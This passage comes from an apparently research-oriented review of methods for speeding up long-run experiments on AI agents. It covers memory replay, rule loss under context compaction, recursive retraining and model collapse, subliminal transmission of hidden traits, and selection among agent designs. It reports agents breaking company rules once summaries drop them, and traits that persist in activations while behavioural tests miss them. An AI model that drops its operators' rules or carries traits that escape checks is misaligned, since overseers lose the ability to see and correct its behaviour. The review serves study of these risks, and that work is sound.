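This supports compression by replay. A replay never reproduces a deployment exactly, because messages that arrived in parallel must be entered one at a time and the records may have gaps or wrong times. If the result depended heavily on the exact order, these small errors could change it. For most of the eight designs, the content of the memory matters more than the order, so an experimenter can process months of messages in batches and still get a useful estimate. With a tree-shaped memory, it would be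 safer to keep the original order.

Replay can't show how an agent's actions change what happens to it next. The people who wrote the 1,867 Enron emails never received any of the agent's replies. If the agent promised somebody access to a database, that person's next email was still the one they had sent in 2001. In the retailer's fleet, a customer who gets a refund outside the rules may come back for another or tell friends to ask for one. Those requests would add more bad notes to the agent's memory, but a replay of last year's conversations doesn't include them.

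A shortened replay may also leave out things that happen while nobody is talking to the agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates how Paul, an agent on a customised version of OpenClaw, lost its assigned character but kept the memory of having had it. To reconstruct the failure, the researchers ran between 1 and 15 "heartbeats", automatic check-ins without a human, before a person asked a question. An experimenter who cut the idle hours from Paul's history would probably have cut the heartbeats too.

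### Letting the agent's answers back into its memory

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds part of the missing loop. Its agents start with a mix of correct and misleading memories, then do three rounds of related tasks. After each round, the program stores the agent's answer as a new memory. In a second version, it also stores feedback from a simulated user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe for one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2.

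| Task and what the program stores | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, answers only | 84 | 83 | 81 |
| Advice, answers and biased feedback | 85 | 86 | 89 |
| Tool use, answers only | 76 | 87 | 84 |
| Tool use, answers and biased feedback | 74 | 93 | 94 |

Each round uses new questions, and the later ones may be harder, so comparing rounds has the same weakness as the Enron count. Comparing the two versions within a round avoids this problem. By round 3, biased feedback had added 8 percentage points for advice and about 10 for tool use. Storing the answers alone had no clear effect on advice.

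The rates are high from the start because the researchers planted misleading entries, and the models were considerably safer without any memory. A user who always rewards the shortcut is also a form of stress, in the sense of the previous section, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how fast an ordinary fleet would get worse. It does show that feedback can push an agent further in a direction that a replay would miss.

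Designers could combine the two methods by replaying six months of real conversations to build a snapshot, then letting the agent continue from there with simulated customers who react to what it does. Only the last few hundred conversations would need live simulation, which takes more compute than replay.

### When a few entries are enough

Problems don't always grow in proportion to the amount of memory. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a handful of memories about a user's private life and then a task from the user's work. In one scenario, the agent has a memory that the user likes to skim novels. When it has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

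Across 105 scenarios and eight models, memories with such a bias moved 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had a model revise each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as strong as possible. When they swapped the memories between scenarios, which removed shared words such as "quick", Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85 per cent of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41 per cent.

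Even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect, so an agent may behave well for months and then change abruptly after storing one entry. Averaging over many agents could hide these abrupt changes in a smooth curve, since each agent would change at a different time. For such failures, replaying 20 different six-month histories would be more informative than replaying one ten-year history.

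The experiment also shows why replay should use the real memory program. Dabas and colleagues tested three widely used memory programs and found that they often dropped the setting in which a user expressed a preference. For example, an entry about novels could become a general instruction to be quick. Pasting the original conversations into the prompt would give the model context that a deployed agent has lost.

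### Rules that disappear from summaries

Long tasks fill up the context as well as the long-term memory. When the context nears its limit, the program usually replaces it with a summary, as in *CoffeeBench*. This is called context compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the summary leaves out is lost to the model for the rest of the session. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found only one, Gemini CLI, that checks its own summaries.

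In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after their history is compacted into a summary. He gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke it. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of trials. The rate was zero when the summary still contained the rule and 38 per cent when it didn't.

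The violation rate for company rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models have learned those norms in training, but they know a company's spending limit only from the context. A refund limit would be at risk in the same way. In a smaller test, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that programs usually don't summarize.

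Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of 15 trials in which the agent broke a company rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looks very reliable when it works from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the trials when it worked from DeepSeek's. If a cheap model writes the summaries in a long simulation, the results could reflect that model more than the agents.

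An agent that works for months goes through many compactions. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted the instruction files of 20 real agents five times in a row, halving the text each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53 per cent of the safety rules after one round and 10 per cent after five.

That comparison changes both the number of times the model summarises and the length of the final text. Five halvings leave about 3 per cent of the text, so there is much less room for rules, however often the model summarises. When the researchers cut the files to a tenth of their length in a single step, only 24 per cent of the rules survived. A deployed agent's summaries don't normally keep shrinking, because new work comes in between compactions, so the five-round figure may exaggerate the loss from repetition.

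Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents doing real work between compactions. To get more compactions into a run, they lowered the amount of text that triggers one from 380,000 tokens to 160,000. The GPT models then averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, compared with two or fewer. This is a simple way to accelerate the process, and it made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the task. For GPT-5.3-Codex, however, it did more than speed up the process. That model did much worse on a test of reproducing research papers, scoring 0.38 at the low threshold and about 0.60 at higher ones.

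In one task, agents had to rebuild a computer program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from a change in the mix of models being averaged. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, and the few runs that reached a thirtieth summary probably came mostly from models that leave out more rules. Tracking each model separately would show how much of the rise is due to this.

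Losses in ordinary use seem to be smaller. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81 per cent of the users' requirements. But the summaries dropped 37 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6 per cent of those about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

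### Does drift level off?

If drift keeps growing, a short replay will underestimate what happens after a year. If it settles at some level, a fairly short run may be enough. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles. They measured drift as D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predictions for its next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in view. D is zero if the two make identical predictions. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

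change in D = a + b·D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below that level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level to 17.6.

This is weak evidence about months of use, because the conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns and the models were fairly small and had no long-term memory. The fitted line is also less convincing than it looks. If D only fluctuates at random between measurements, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, so b will be negative even if nothing pulls the model back.

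Lam and colleagues argue the opposite. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries can reach T·ε, which grows for as long as the agent runs. Checking the program's memory against a full record of the original events every N summaries limits the error that builds up between checks to N·ε. These are upper limits, and some errors may cancel out, so the argument shows only that drift could keep growing.

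Drift probably levels off only if something keeps correcting it. In the previous section's example, the number of bad notes levelled off because every audit removed 80 per cent of them. In a short conversation, the original goal is still in the context and may have a similar effect. Once a summary drops a rule, the rule stays lost unless a person or a program repeats it. When Chen had the program restore the rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero.

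Researchers who use agents to simulate people face a similar question about how long an agent stays in character. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) warn that agents like Smallville's can become inconsistent over long runs, especially when their identity depends on retrieved text. A half-life, the number of turns after which an agent follows its persona half as closely, would be a convenient way to extrapolate such a decline. With a half-life of ten turns, adherence would fall to a quarter of its initial level after 20 turns and to about 3 per cent after 50. This calculation would be wrong if adherence levelled off above zero.

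The half-life also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different degrees of attention deficit disorder. The models' descriptions of their own symptoms hardly changed between turn 6 and turn 18, while observers' ratings of the stronger personas fell. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that agents lost their character faster in conversations with a practical goal than in conversations about the persona, so a half-life measured in one kind of conversation may be wrong for another.

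In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows over long runs. Task success fell by 42 per cent, and drift sped up after a few hundred interactions. Rath describes these results as projections. They depend on the assumptions of his model and aren't measurements of working agents, so they can't help to decide whether real drift levels off.

Memory snapshots could help if the experiments were larger. With 40 probes and a violation rate of 0.4, the result at each checkpoint has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Repeating the same probes at every checkpoint removes some of this noise, but a curve that is flattening out would still be hard to tell from one that is climbing slowly. With 600 probes, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The replay also has to continue until the memory program is deleting or overwriting entries about as fast as it adds them, because a curve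 that is still rising before then is weak evidence of where it will end.

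## Repeating model retraining over many generations

An agent's model stays the same until the developer retrains it, however much the agent's memory grows. Retraining can pass the agent's habits on to its successors even if nobody copies its notes. A single round at full scale takes months and a great deal of money, so researchers retrain a small model ten times in a row instead. Some of these experiments have produced alarming results, and much of the disagreement about them is over how closely the experiments resemble real retraining.

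### How the loop works

When the retailer's developer retrains the model, some of the agents' chats, notes, code and logs enter the training data. The new model then writes material for the next round. Each round is a retraining generation, and the chain of models is a lineage. The loop can also happen by accident, when developers collect web pages without knowing that a model wrote them.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round t as a mixture:

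D_t = (1 − λ_t)·D_0 + λ_t·p_t

D_0 is human writing, p_t is what the current model writes, and λ_t is the share of the next model's training data that the current model wrote. If λ_t is 1, the next model trains on no human writing.

Each round can lose information in several ways. A finite sample misses some rare cases, the new model may be unable to represent everything in the data, and training may not find the best fit. Programs also often set the model to favour likely words, which loses more information. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a perfect model would then produce too much common text. The retailer's agents might be able to refuse a refund politely in five ways but use only two, and their successors would be trained on only those two.

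A laboratory version of the loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a set of samples.
2. The researchers filter the samples and, in some designs, mix in human data.
3. They train the next model on the result, starting either from the previous model or from a fresh copy of the original.
4. They test the new model and return to step 1.

### The simplest case

The loss from finite samples is easiest to see without a language model. Draw n values from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and calculate their mean and variance, a measure of how widely they spread. Then draw n new values from the curve with that mean and variance, fit a new curve to them, and repeat. On average, each round changes the variance as follows:

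expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance

The variance shrinks because the values in a sample are always a little closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With a sample size of n = 100, each round keeps 99 per cent of the variance, so about 90 per cent remains after 10 rounds and 37 per cent after 100. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) explains that the curve eventually narrows to a single point if the process continues. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that this takes roughly n rounds.

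These percentages are averages over many chains, and a few chains that happen to widen pull them up. The median chain has only about 13 per cent of its variance left after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain matters more than the average, since a developer can't afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

Rare words can disappear in a similar way. Suppose one conversation in a set of 10,000 uses a certain phrase, and the next model reproduces the phrase at exactly that rate. There is a 37 per cent chance that the next 10,000 conversations won't contain it, and once it is gone, nothing in the loop can bring it back. A phrase that occurs in ten conversations has only about a 0.005 per cent chance of being lost in one round. Suresh and colleagues find that the time until a word disappears from a model's output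 grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text.

For the normal distribution, what remains depends almost entirely on the number of rounds divided by the number of samples per round. Ten rounds with 100 samples do about the same damage as 1,000 rounds with 10,000 samples. This rule is about as close as retraining comes to the Arrhenius formula, and it suggests that shrinking the training set can accelerate the process with little compute. The rule covers only losses from sampling. More samples won't help if the model can't represent something in the data.

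### Keeping the old data

The result changes if the experimenter keeps the old data. The table shows the expected variance, as a percentage of the original, when the first model learns from 100 real values.

| What each later round uses | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 values from the latest model | 90 | 37 | 0 |
| 90 values from the latest model and 10 new real ones | 96 | 95 | 95 |
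| All earlier data, plus 100 values from the latest model | 98 | 98 | 98 |

In the second row, the real values pull the curve back each time it narrows, much as the audits in the earlier example kept the number of bad notes from growing. In the third row, the pool keeps getting larger, so each new batch matters less. Round k multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(n·k²)

With n = 100, the loss in the tenth round is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6 per cent, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

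By round 100, real values make up 1 per cent of that pool, yet the curve has barely changed. Most of the other values came from models that were still close to the original. The share of human data is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows what happened to the older data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacing and accumulating data with real generative models, including language models, and found that accumulation avoided the collapse.

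### The first alarm, and the objections to it

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in 2024 with a *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Their language model was OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. They distinguished two stages of collapse, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes. In early collapse the model loses the rare parts of the data, and in late collapse its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

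Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, objected that researchers were using "model collapse" for several different failures. They also considered many of the experiments unrealistic, for example because later models learned only from model-written data. Developers usually collect more data for each new model, including new human writing. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

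A loop without human data is therefore a stress test, and it can't show how soon a real lineage would collapse.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to meet these objections. In their experiments with small Llama and Gemma models, the data grew at each of six stages, and the share of new human text fell from 100 per cent to about a sixth. They couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages, so a three-stage test of the same loop might have missed it. But their design is still harsher than ordinary accumulation. At every stage, the latest model rewrote all the older text, so no human text stayed in the data for more than one stage.

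Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied the more realistic case mathematically. In their set-up, each round adds fresh real data and fresh model-written data to a pool that keeps everything. They proved that the model approaches the true distribution, with an error after t rounds that is at most proportional to

t^(−min(p, α))

α is the share of the new data that is real, and p describes how quickly the same kind of model improves with clean data. If α is larger than p, contamination doesn't slow the guaranteed rate. If the two are equal, the rate has an extra logarithmic factor.

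If α is smaller, the guarantee can be very weak, because halving the limit on the error takes 2^(1/α) times as many rounds. If p is 0.5 and a fifth of the new data is real, the factor is 2⁵, or 32, so a limit reached in round 10 halves only in round 320. A developer who retrains every three months would need about another 78 years. The actual error may fall much faster, since the theorem gives only an upper limit, but proving that the model converges does not by itself show that the error will fall soon.

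The theorem also assumes that the real data keep coming from the same distribution. If that data has a fixed bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. For example, if the retailer records only chats that customers finish, its models will get steadily better at describing customers who finish their chats.

How much human data is needed to stop the decline is an open question. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that adding a small fixed share isn't enough. That is worse than the table above suggests, presumably because language models have other sources of error besides sampling.

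### When a model reviews its own code

Developers rarely train on everything their models write. They discard duplicates, broken code and obvious errors, and they increasingly use AI to do this. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared three kinds of review over five rounds of retraining, using four code-writing models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, each model wrote programs, the review selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on those for 3,000 steps.

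One condition had no review. In another, each program had to pass a fixed outside check, either that it compiled or that it wasn't too short or repetitive. In the self-review condition, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the top-scoring quarter. The scores were based either on the probability it assigned to the text or on whether it rated "good" or "bad" as the better label.

The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ programming problems that Qwen2.5-Coder solved. Every other model also finished below its starting score under every kind of review.

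| Review | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 26 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Must compile | 37 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Length and repetition | 37 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Self-review by probability | 37 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Self-review by "good" or "bad" | 37 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Skipping review looks clearly best after one round but worst after five, so anyone who stopped after the first round would have drawn the opposite conclusion about whether to review.

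The ranking at round 5 is also uncertain. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so a score near 10 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, and differences between training runs add to that uncertainty. Another experiment flipped a random fraction of the outside check's decisions. With no errors, the model kept 23 per cent of its original score on HumanEval, an easier version of the test. With 5 per cent of decisions flipped it kept 4 per cent, and with 20 per cent flipped it kept 26 per cent. This pattern probably reflects large variation between single runs rather than a benefit from more errors.

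It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from training on model-written programs, since 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs could damage a model even if people had written the programs. The code study lacks the control that would settle this, a model that goes through the same repeated training on human data alone. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of social bias, includes such a control.

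Song and colleagues nevertheless have a good argument for why self-review might stop working. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The share of c in the next training set is then

q(c) = p(c)·r(c)/Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the reviewer accepts everything the model writes with the same probability, r(c) equals Z, the two cancel, and q(c) is just p(c).

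Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct. A reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of the correct programs and 30 per cent of the wrong ones lets through 270 correct programs and 210 wrong ones, so 56 per cent of the training set is correct. If the reviewer later accepts 90 per cent of both, the training set contains 270 correct programs and 630 wrong ones, so only 30 per cent of it is correct, the same as with no review.

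A model that reviews its own work may drift into this state because language models tend to rate text in their own style highly. As retraining narrows the model's style, it rates more of its own programs as correct. Retraining doesn't change the compiler, which keeps rejecting code that won't compile.

The experiments support this account less than the theorem does. The "good" or "bad" review always kept exactly a quarter of the programs, so it couldn't literally come to accept everything. It also gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The better evidence comes from running the selected code. In round 5, Qwen2.5-Coder's self-review made no visible difference to the share of programs that ran successfully, which was 32 per cent with self-review and 33 per cent without review, compared with 90 per cent when programs had to compile.

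Outside checks have limits too. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer, and on both main tests StarCoder2 ended with lower scores when code had to compile than when there was no review. In another test, fresh, verified code replaced 5 per cent of the training set. The model kept 18 per cent of its original score, compared with 25 per cent without the fresh code. This suggests that 5 per cent is too little to help much, though the results are too noisy to show that fresh code does harm.

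### A preference for owls over ten generations

For an agent simulation, habits may matter more than programming scores. The retailer wants to know whether an agent's tendency to give generous refunds will persist five models later. The closest experiment studied a preference for owls.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2026 for a single round of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built on that work in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeating the training for ten generations. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short answers praising owls, then asked this "teacher" to continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then continued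 number sequences to train the next one, and so on to generation ten.

The experiment used three such lineages, and every model had to choose an animal in response to 20 different prompts. The teachers mentioned owls in all their answers. The first generation did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

An experimenter who had stopped after one generation might have assumed that every later one would also keep 55.6 per cent of the preference. That predicts

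0.556¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent in generation ten. The observed figure was some 75 times higher.

The extrapolation failed because the first step was a different process from the rest. The first student learned from a model that had been given text about owls, while later students learned from models that had been given only numbers. Each model kept on average 86 per cent of its predecessor's rate from generation one to five, and 93 per cent from five to ten. Even extrapolating from generation five at 86 per cent would have predicted a rate of 14 per cent for generation ten, which is much closer but still too low.

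Ten generations are too few to show where the owl rates will end up. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the rates, one that falls towards zero and one that levels off at 23 per cent, and both fit reasonably well. By generation 30, the first would be down to about 3 per cent.

### Traits that behaviour doesn't show

Vo and colleagues also measured the models' activations, the internal numbers a language model produces while it reads a prompt. They measured how far the owl training had moved the teachers' activations from those of the original model, and in which direction. They then measured how far each student's activations had moved in the same direction. In generation ten, the students' activations had still moved 57.5 per cent as far as their teachers', although the students mentioned owls only 21 per cent as often.

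The gap was larger when the researchers changed the system prompt from Qwen's default, which all the training had used. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still displaced in the teachers' direction on every prompt.

This displacement alone doesn't prove that the models still preferred owls, because a fourth lineage, which never passed on the preference, also showed some displacement under the default prompt. In a more convincing test, the researchers took the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activations. With the empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 19 per cent of answers. The same procedure with a student from an owl-free control lineage produced no mentions of owls.

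A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait because it uses a different prompt from the training or because it checks for the wrong thing. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with a favourite colour, animal, city or other preference. In 75 per cent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student like green. Checking activations, as Vo and colleagues did, requires the original teachers and so works only for a trait that someone already suspects.

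The owl result comes from a narrow set-up with one 7-billion-parameter model and a harmless preference. The researchers used low-rank training, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Other researchers have found that subliminal learning disappears when they train all the weights. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three lineages because an unusually large share of the teacher's replies passed the filter, so the decay rates aren't an estimate for a randomly chosen lineage.

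The amount of data mattered too. In the fourth lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, and only 444 of its 30,000 replies survived. When the researchers cut the training set of a successful lineage to 444 sequences, the first student mentioned owls in 4 per cent of answers instead of 37 per cent (on an older set of prompts). Small training sets make a model lose variety faster but can also stop a hidden trait from spreading, so using less data to speed up retraining could exaggerate one kind of drift and hide another.

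### Starting again or carrying on

Vo and colleagues trained every generation from a fresh copy of the same model. A developer may instead continue from the latest version, which can change the direction of the result. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a model a persona or belief and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. With ordinary training on examples, the trait mostly faded or stayed the same. In the rare cases where it grew, the model's writing usually became less coherent.

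They also tried preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The trait could grow reliably when they kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, but this growth disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time.

If the retailer's developer trains a fresh base model on chats each generation, a habit of granting refunds will more likely fade than grow. If the developer instead keeps adjusting one model with customers' preferences, the experiment has to do the same, because restarting from a base model each time could miss the habit's growth altogether.

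### How much time a generation stands for

A generation has no standard length in months. Ten rounds at the retailer's pace represent two and a half years, but completely new models come out at longer intervals. Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023, Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, gaps of five and nine months. At that pace, ten generations would take between 4 and 7.5 years.

Even an accurate release calendar gives the wrong conversion if a laboratory round contains far more model-written data than a real one. In the owl lineages, every model after the teacher learned only from its predecessor's numbers. If agents' chats make up a tenth of the retailer's training data, one experimental round isn't equivalent to one of the retailer's, and nobody knows how many it would equal. It is safer to use the real mixture in the experiment, even if the changes are then smaller and harder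 to measure.

The harshest experiments leave out new human data, which is probably their most important omission. According to both the theory and the experiments with accumulated data, enough new human data can prevent the loss of variety. Its effect on hidden traits is less certain. Vo and colleagues list as an open question whether such a trait survives when a model learns from several sources at once.

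Another difference is whether the training data is filtered. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyses a game in which a program must learn to produce valid sentences while an opponent mixes the program's own past outputs into its examples. In the easiest version, where a fixed number of examples is always enough, the program can do as well as it would without those outputs by restricting what it writes at first and then ignoring examples it recognises as its own. In some harder versions, no strategy works. Real developers also often can't tell which text their models wrote. Filters based on content may fail too, since the students in the owl experiment picked up a preference for owls from data that never mentioned them.

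*Technohybridism* (2026) points out that in society, people or institutions also select which machine-written text lasts long enough to become training data. This selection could remove errors, or it could favour them, for instance if the retailer keeps only chats with happy customers. An experiment that trains on a random sample of chats would miss both effects.

Changing the base model between generations may stop a hidden trait from being passed on. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, such traits passed between models only if the two shared a base or behaved very similarly. Other researchers have since found that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures, so a new base model isn't guaranteed to stop it. Any model can also learn a habit that is visible in the text, such as granting refunds, by training on chats in which agents do it.

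Real models learn from the output of several developers' models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that a variety of models can slow the loss of knowledge, since one model may retain knowledge that another loses. But the models may become more alike if every developer trains on the others' output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects.

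These differences affect some findings more than others. The number of rounds before a model collapses, the ranking of the review methods and the 21 per cent owl rate all depend on the set-up, and rounds shouldn't be converted into months. It is safer to conclude that a loop without enough outside data loses rare material first, because that follows from sampling itself. The argument about reviewers also holds for any pipeline in which the reviewer stops distinguishing good from bad. The owl lineages are one convincing example, which is enough to show that a trait can get past a strict filter and last ten generations.

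A useful experiment for the retailer would run ten rounds of retraining on the developer's real mixture of human and agent-written chats, either restarting or continuing from the previous model, whichever the developer does. It would need several lineages, because single lineages vary so much, and a control that repeats the training on human chats alone. The tests should include rare requests and more than one system prompt. Keeping the model from every round would let the researchers trace an odd habit noticed in round eight back to when it began.

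## Speeding up selection among agent designs

As the retailer replaces poorly rated designs with copies of well-rated ones, the typical agent in its fleet may come to behave quite differently, even though none of the surviving designs has changed. Experimenters can speed up this selection by replacing agents every few minutes instead of every month. In one experiment, the agents' accuracy changed dramatically within 25 rounds. But experimenters can detect only strong selection in a run that short, and a design with a slight advantage could take years to spread through a real fleet.

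### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin wrote that selection requires variation, heredity and differential copying. Agent designs therefore have to differ, their copies have to resemble them, and some have to leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

Deployed agents can meet all three conditions for selection. Their prompts, tools and underlying models vary. An agent with a copied prompt behaves much like the original, and retraining on an agent's chats can also pass on its habits. Some agents are copied more than others because users switch to products they like better, firms copy prompts that worked well elsewhere, and developers retire models that few people use. These ordinary business decisions can change agents' behaviour without anyone intending it.

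The process stalls if one condition is missing. For example, the retailer could keep dropping its worst-rated agents but have a consultant write every replacement from scratch. Removing the worst designs would improve the fleet a little, but the new designs wouldn't build on the good ones.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created these conditions deliberately. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, the agents all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They differed only in their system prompts, which Claude had produced by rewriting a plain starting prompt "with variation".

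Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free. In the other, errors were free but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and chose a parent for its replacement at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt for the new agent. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rule or their results, so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

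The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral control with no payments ten times. In each round of the control, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 (%) | Accuracy in round 25 (%) | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37 | 94 | 312 | 443 |
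| Tokens charged | 37 | 10 | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38 | 67 | 310 | 383 |

The difference shows in the surviving prompts, which included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" when the market fined errors. When it charged for tokens, one surviving prompt read "You are a silent calculator".

Selection was very strong in both markets. An agent with accuracy a in the first market gained on average 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round, so it needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37 per cent, it lost 215 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. In the second market, the break-even point was 100 tokens. The average agent still used more than that in round 25 and was losing 60 units a round, so a longer run might have produced even shorter answers.

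### Why a run without rewards is necessary

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent with selection, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral control, where being right gave agents no advantage. Selection therefore does not explain the whole rise. The increase in the control is probably due to copying bias. When Claude rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add instructions that lead to longer and more careful work, and these build up over repeated rewrites.

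The rise in the control wasn't statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons, which raised its p-value from 0.039 to 0.117. Ten runs can't rule out chance, but they don't show that Claude's rewriting is unbiased either. Comparing conditions in the final round is safer. In the market where errors were costly, accuracy was 27 points higher than in the control, and in the market where tokens were costly, it was 57 points lower. Both differences were significant, as was the lower token use in the second market. The higher token use in the first market was not, so selection may not have caused it.

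The control replaced two agents per round, while the first market, which fined errors, replaced only 0.74 on average, so the control's prompts were rewritten more. Copying bias in the first market was therefore probably smaller than 29 points, and comparing that market with the control may understate the effect of selection. A second control with 0.74 random replacements per round would settle this. The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost the same as the control.

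The control also shows how many lineages can die out by chance. Each run began with 20 founding agents, and by the last round of the control only 6.7 of them had surviving descendants on average. Where tokens were costly, the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs every remaining agent descended from the same founder. A researcher who sees a few lineages take over a fleet needs a control like this to judge how much of the takeover chance could explain.

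Earlier work lacked this comparison. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving, and the higher-scoring half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the models might have tended to write more generous or meaner strategies with each generation, regardless of the scores.

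### Traits that nobody paid for

The second market charged for tokens and ignored accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning that they change together because they share a cause. A language model that multiplies five-digit numbers without writing down the steps usually gets the answer wrong. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and nearly as strong in the neutral control, so it comes from the model, and selection only acted on it.

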